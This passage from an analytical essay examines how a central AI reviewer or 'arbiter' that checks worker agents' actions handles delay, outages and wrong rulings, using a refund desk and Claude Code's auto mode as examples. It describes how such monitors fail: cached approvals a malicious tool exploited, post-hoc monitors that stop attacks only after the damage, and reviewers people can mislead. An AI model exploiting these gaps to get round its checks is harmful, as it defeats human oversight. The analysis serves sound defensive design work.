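Anthropic says a false block leads to a single retry. If a retry takes about 6 seconds, including the new ruling, two retries add 12 seconds to a run whose 500 rulings take nearly 17 minutes. But if any false block ended the run, only about 13% of runs with 500 rulings would finish. That would rule out work like the job Vorwerck describes at the self-driving company Nuro, where an agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

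Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, but doesn't say how many of those denials were mistakes.

Retries are less useful at the refund desk, because if the arbiter wrongly denies a refund, the worker has no safer way to give the customer the same money. It can appeal with more facts or give the customer the wrong answer.

### Fixed rules and cached rulings

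The cheapest way to cut delay is to settle easy cases in code. OpenAI advises Codex customers to approve precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, because broad rules can remove the protection entirely. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had the kind of "python" rule that auto mode ignores. They also found one user who had always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off.

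Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, combined fixed rules with a cache, a store of earlier rulings that software can reuse. Their system controls system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. It handles each request in this order:

1. If the arbiter has already ruled on the same request during the current task, the software repeats that ruling.
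2. Otherwise, it looks for a match among 60 fixed rules, all of which allow something.
3. If no rule matches, it checks whether the arbiter has approved everything in a folder or group of web pages that contains the item.
4. If not, the arbiter, a language model, decides, and the software stores its ruling.

An average programming task produced about 28,000 requests. Fixed rules settled 96.7% of them and cached rulings settled 3.3%, which left an average of 7.8 for the arbiter. At 3.3 seconds per call, those took about 25 seconds and cost less than half a cent per task. Sending every request to the arbiter would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

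Even so, the average task time rose 79%, from 60 seconds to 108, and model costs per task rose 38%. The arbiter's calls account for only about half of the extra time. Intercepting thousands of system calls may account for some of the rest.

In return, the attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 10.6%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Of harmless tool calls, 3.4% had at least one request wrongly denied, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because most programs could continue without the file they had requested. Fixed rules alone stopped every attack but cut the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 73% to 8%.

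The cache contributed to 2 of the 36 successful attacks. In one, the arbiter let a harmless search command read a file about the computer's processors and extended the approval to the file's whole system folder. A malicious tool later read a different setting in that folder, and the software allowed it without a new ruling from the arbiter. A cached ruling can also become outdated, for example if an attacker changes a script after the arbiter approves it.

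AgentBouncer discards its cache after each task, because another task may need different permissions. A refund desk would benefit from reusing rulings across customers, but its cases would rarely match exactly. The savings would therefore depend on how many questions have obvious answers. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), faster checks settled all but 3.1% of decisions, which cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. In Gosmar and Dahl's tests, the two rules precise enough to use on their own settled only 89 of 1,000 messages. At the refund desk, most questions about fault would still go to the arbiter.

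### A small model before a large one

A small model can clear routine cases and send the rest to a larger one. If the small model takes *s* seconds, the large one takes *t* seconds, and the small one passes on a fraction *f* of cases, the mean time is *s* + *ft*. Passing on 8.5% of cases would give a mean of 0.28 seconds, using the two times from the *Safety Sentry* test, 0.15 and 1.57 seconds. The large model would also have a much shorter queue.

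The disadvantage is that the large model never checks the harmful actions that the small one allows. An operator can make the small model stricter, but it then passes more cases to the large model. Joos and Pradel found that a later Llama Guard model, used alone, refused about 72% of harmless tool calls. A first stage that strict would pass on most cases and save little time.

Small models can also be slow in practice. The classifier in *Parallax* should have taken 10–50 milliseconds but took 1.9 seconds, mostly because of the software that loaded it.

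### Checking after the action

Workers don't have to wait if a monitor checks their actions afterwards. Gosmar and Dahl concluded that the models they ran on a laptop were fast enough for this but too slow to approve each message in a live conversation.

The monitor still needs enough capacity to keep up. If each case takes 9.5 seconds, one monitor can check about 380 cases an hour. If the refund desk produces 1,440 an hour, more than 1,000 cases are waiting after the first hour, and by the end of the day the monitor is checking refunds that the desk paid many hours earlier.

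Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with AgentSentinel, which lets an operation happen, then checks it with a model and kills the program responsible if the model flags it. Attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time against AgentSentinel and 10.6% against AgentBouncer. In 24 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the program but the full damage was still done. In 37 more, it stopped the attack only after part of the damage was done. In one case, it correctly flagged the deletion of a system file, but the file was already gone.

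AgentSentinel wasn't faster either. It made about 64 model calls per task and increased the average task time by 356%. Part of its higher attack rate came from events it didn't monitor or couldn't capture in enough detail, so timing explains only some of the difference.

Besanson suggests comparing the expected wait for a decision with how long the action can be undone. If the shop can cancel a card refund for up to an hour after issuing it, a monitor with a ten-minute backlog can stop a bad refund, but one that is three hours behind can't. Goodwill credits that customers can spend immediately leave almost no time, so the desk would need to check those before issuing them.

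## What happens when the arbiter is unavailable or wrong?

If the arbiter is unavailable, every worker that needs a ruling has to wait or act without one. If the arbiter is wrong, the workers carry on as usual and repeat its mistake, so it may take days for anyone to notice. Retries and backups help when the arbiter is unavailable but do little about wrong rulings.

### Failing closed and failing open

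If the arbiter goes down for an hour, the refund desk can fail closed and hold every refund that needs a ruling, or fail open and pay them all. The better choice depends on how many requests the arbiter would have denied and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose one request in ten should be denied and a kettle costs $60. Failing open then loses $6 per request on average. Failing closed makes the nine honest customers wait, so it is cheaper if an hour's delay costs the shop less than about $6.67 for each of them. For an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a team's branches, failing closed is nearly always better. Failing open also gives dishonest customers a reason to wait for an outage or cause one.

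The desk could keep paying refunds within 14 days, since those need no ruling. It could also pay small disputed claims and hold the large ones.

### What Claude Code does without a ruling

Claude Code mostly fails closed. Reading files, editing the project and running commands that the user's own rules allow still work, because those actions don't normally go to the reviewer. For everything else, the outcome depends on what went wrong, according to Anthropic:

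| Failure | With a user present | In an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overloaded, timed out or unreachable | Action blocked, and the worker usually retries | Same |
| Reviewer's answer unreadable | Action blocked, but a retry usually works | Same |
| Separate safety filter refuses the review because of earlier text in the conversation | Action blocked, and the worker moves on to other tasks | Same, except that some subagents get an error |
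| Transcript too long, and Claude Code can't shorten it | User approves or denies the action | Action doesn't run, but the run continues |
| Anthropic's servers review the action but return no verdict | Action blocked, and the turn stops after ten such responses in a row | Action blocked, and the run ends after ten such responses in a row |

Claude Code automatically asks the user only when the transcript is too long. Retrying can't fix that, since the transcript won't get shorter. Retrying doesn't help with the safety filter either, but in that case the user has to leave auto mode to approve the action.

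In an earlier version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, a transcript that was too long ended an unattended run. Now the worker can finish whatever doesn't need the blocked action, though it may leave a job half done. Until the limit of ten responses was added recently, a worker could keep getting denials from a broken check without ever stopping.

Subagents' finished reports still reach the parent without a review, which is reasonable because withholding them wouldn't undo anything the subagents had done.

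A reviewer can also fail while its model is working normally. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made every review request fail, so auto mode denied every action it checked until the software renewed the token. Claude Code now renews the token and tries again. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud can have a similar problem if the account has access to the worker's model but not the reviewer's. Every retry then fails until somebody changes the permissions.

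OpenAI's Codex distinguishes a timeout from a denial. After a timeout, it tells the worker that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe, so the worker can reasonably try the same action again, which it shouldn't do after a denial. A refund desk should make the same distinction. Otherwise, a worker might tell a customer that the shop had refused a claim nobody had considered, and the decision log might store the timeout as a precedent for denying similar claims.

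### Scattered failures and outages

Suppose the arbiter answers 99.9% of calls and a worker needs 50 rulings to finish a run. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one call fails is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If forty workers each do one such run, about two of them will have a call fail. One retry per call would reduce the share of runs that get stuck to about 0.005%, because the chance of two failures in a row is one in a million.

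The same 99.9% could instead mean that the arbiter works perfectly except for one outage of 43 minutes a month. An hour-long run would then have only about a 0.24% chance of overlapping the outage. But the outage would stop all forty workers at once, and quick retries wouldn't help.

Real services have both kinds of failure. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for its API over the 90 days to August 26, or nearly 12 hours of downtime. If each call had an independent 0.54% chance of failing, 24% of runs with 50 calls would include at least one failed call. The true share is probably lower because much of the downtime came in blocks.

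The incidents below come from Anthropic's status page (2026), IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), and Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which copies Anthropic's log.

| Date in 2026 | What had errors | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 minutes |
| September 22 | Mythos, Fable and Opus 5 models | 80 minutes |
| September 29 | All the main services, including the API and Claude Code | 59 minutes |
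| November 16 | Sonnet 5.5 and other models, across the API and Claude Code | 73 minutes |
| November 23 | Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and others | 78 minutes |

None of these reports mentions auto mode's reviewer, so they don't show how many reviews failed. On September 29, the workers would also have had trouble running. The September 3 incident is more relevant because it affected only Sonnet 5, which was the default reviewer model by November. A worker running on Opus could have kept going while its reviewer was failing.

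An outage also causes delays after it ends. During a 59-minute outage, the refund desk would send its arbiter about 1,400 questions. Because the arbiter is normally busy 80% of the time, it would need almost four more hours to clear the backlog.

### Backup arbiters

A backup arbiter can take over when the main one fails. If each were unavailable 0.1% of the time and their failures were independent, both would be down 0.0001% of the time. But if a fifth of the main arbiter's failures also took down the backup, that figure would rise 200-fold, to 0.02%.

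Another Claude model might have been a good backup on September 3, but probably not on November 23, when errors affected models across Anthropic's range. To cover an incident like that, the desk would need a model from another company, on separate servers and with separate login credentials.

If Anthropic's servers don't review a Claude Code session at all, Claude Code sends separate review requests instead. If the customer's provider doesn't offer the default reviewer model, the session's own model usually does the reviewing. That keeps reviews going, but the worker and reviewer are then copies of the same model and may make more of the same mistakes.

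A backup can also make rulings less consistent. Different models often interpret the same rules differently, so a customer's refund could depend on whether the main arbiter was working. The backup would need the same rules, fact sheets and stored rulings. The desk could treat the backup's rulings on new questions as provisional, so that the main arbiter or the owner reviews them before they bind later cases.

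### One mistake across forty workers

A central check can be available and still wrong. According to Pingoru, Anthropic disclosed on October 7 that it had incorrectly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits. Its services then refused requests from those organisations, including through the API and Claude Code. A spending limit needs much less interpretation than a refund policy, but the effect was like a wrong ruling by an arbiter, because a single mistake blocked everyone who depended on the check.

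To compare this with scattered mistakes, suppose each of forty workers has a 5% chance of misreading a clause, and their mistakes are independent. On average, two workers misread it. Now suppose a single arbiter has a 5% chance of misreading the clause, stores its reading and applies it to everyone. The average is still two wrong workers, but the risk is very different:

| | Forty independent workers | One arbiter with a stored reading |
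|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Chance that nobody is wrong | 13% | 95% |
| Chance that all forty are wrong | Practically zero | 5% |

The standard deviation measures how far the number of mistakes typically is from its average. With the arbiter, the desk usually makes no mistakes on the clause, but occasionally it gets every case wrong.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because copies of one model don't make independent mistakes. If the correlation between any two workers' mistakes is ρ, the standard deviation for *n* workers with error rate *p* is:

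√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation for forty workers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 8.7 |

A correlation of 0.9 is plausible. Suppose that, of every 100 clauses, the model always misreads four, misreads another two half the time, and reads the rest correctly. Its average error rate is 5%, and the correlation between two copies' mistakes is about 0.9. The workers would then fail together almost as often as the arbiter fails.

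Ayyagari's repeated trials support this, because the models gave the same verdict every time on most comparisons. When such a verdict is wrong, copies that see the same text will usually make the same mistake. But refund workers don't all see the same text, so their mistakes should be less correlated than those of repeated calls on one case. How much extra risk an arbiter adds depends on this correlation, which nobody seems to have measured for workers like these.

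The figure of 8.7 also assumes that the arbiter stores its reading of the rulebook. The reviewers in coding agents make a new model call for each action, so a chance misreading affects one ruling and may not recur. The calls still share every mistake that comes from the rulebook or from how the model usually reads it.

People can also mislead reviewers into approving harmful actions, and if every worker relies on the same reviewer, one successful attempt may work against all of them.

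### Finding and fixing a wrong ruling

The best argument for an arbiter here is that one consistent mistake is easier to find and fix than forty scattered ones. Suppose the courier question comes up 200 times a day, every claim is valid, and 1% of wrongly denied customers complain to the owner. If the arbiter always denies these claims, the owner gets two complaints a day on average. If independent workers wrongly deny 5% of them, ten customers a day are wrongly denied, and the owner gets about one complaint every ten days.

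In both cases, the shop wrongly denies about 100 customers for each complaint, so the arbiter doesn't reduce the harm before the owner hears about it. The arbiter helps afterwards, because several similar complaints in a few days suggest a faulty rule, while one every ten days looks like an isolated slip. The owner can then correct the stored ruling once and search the log for every case that relied on it.

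Spot checks also work better when the arbiter's mistakes are consistent. If it is always wrong about courier delays, the owner needs to check only one such case to find the problem. If its mistakes were independent and occurred in 5% of cases, the owner would have to check 59 cases to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Customers rarely complain about refunds they shouldn't have received, so an arbiter that wrongly approves claims could go unnoticed for a long time. A monitor that looks for conflicting rulings won't catch the errors, because the arbiter's rulings are all consistent. The owner therefore has to check some approvals at random, including ones nobody has questioned.

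A correction can also introduce new mistakes. The changes Anthropic made after Apollo Research's tests improved auto mode's reviewer overall, but the reviewer began to miss a few attacks it had caught before. When a shared reviewer is updated, any new mistakes affect every worker that relies on it. The refund desk should test a correction on old cases with known answers before applying it to all forty workers.

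### Panels of judges

Alternatively, three judges can rule on each question, with the majority deciding. If each judge is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But suppose the wording of 4% of questions misleads all three judges, and their other mistakes are independent. If each judge is still wrong 5% of the time overall, the majority is wrong 4% of the time, so adding two judges removes only a fifth of the mistakes.

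Using different models should reduce this overlap, but even a person and a model can miss the same things. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those auto mode missed, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would have cut the misses only from 116 to 110. The commands auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

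The judges should also rule before they see each other's answers. Reid and colleagues warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of evaluating a case independently. A panel that discusses the case before ruling might reach a unanimous answer that reflects little more than the opinion of whichever judge spoke first.

The voting rule also affects which mistakes the panel makes. If a single denial blocks an action, the panel will miss fewer harmful actions but block more acceptable ones, as happened when Jing and colleagues required two reviewers to agree. A majority vote balances the two kinds of mistake more evenly. If the judges split, the desk could send the question to the owner, though this won't catch cases where all the judges make the same mistake.

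If an arbiter stores its rulings, a panel is probably most useful the first time a question comes up. Three judges could rule once on courier delays before the answer applies to every worker, and the desk would then reuse that answer instead of calling three judges for each customer. A reviewer that judges each action afresh would need the whole panel every time.

### Appeals to a person

A person can correct mistakes that all the models share, but only if they look carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The gap suggests that people engage more when they get an occasional substantial decision instead of a stream of small ones. It doesn't prove that they review plans better, because users may reject a plan over taste and most permission requests are harmless.

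The refund desk should therefore keep appeals few and give the manager the customer's own words, the tracking record and the rule, as well as the arbiter's reason, so that the manager can reconsider the case. If a worker finds a fact the arbiter didn't have, such as the customer's message about the misleading email, the worker should be able to appeal without waiting for a complaint.

When an appeal succeeds, somebody should also check the ruling behind it. If the manager refunds one kettle but leaves the stored ruling unchanged, the arbiter will deny the next customer with the same claim. But an appeal may succeed because of unusual facts, so the manager should record whether the decision corrects the ruling or only makes an exception to it.

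### Limiting what one ruling can cover

The desk can also limit the damage from a wrong ruling before anyone finds the mistake. For example, a ruling on courier delays could apply only under the current version of the rules, and only when the shop booked the courier and the customer didn't change the delivery. It could also expire after 20 refunds unless the owner confirms it.

If the arbiter wrongly approved those claims, the limit would cap the loss at 20 × $60, or $1,200. Without it, 200 mistaken refunds a day for three days would cost $36,000. The limit should count refunds across all forty workers, because a separate limit of 20 per worker would allow 800 refunds.

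With narrow limits, however, the same question comes back more often, and if it is borderline, customers before and after the limit could easily get opposite answers. Asking the owner to confirm the existing ruling avoids that, and the owner has to do it only once for each question.
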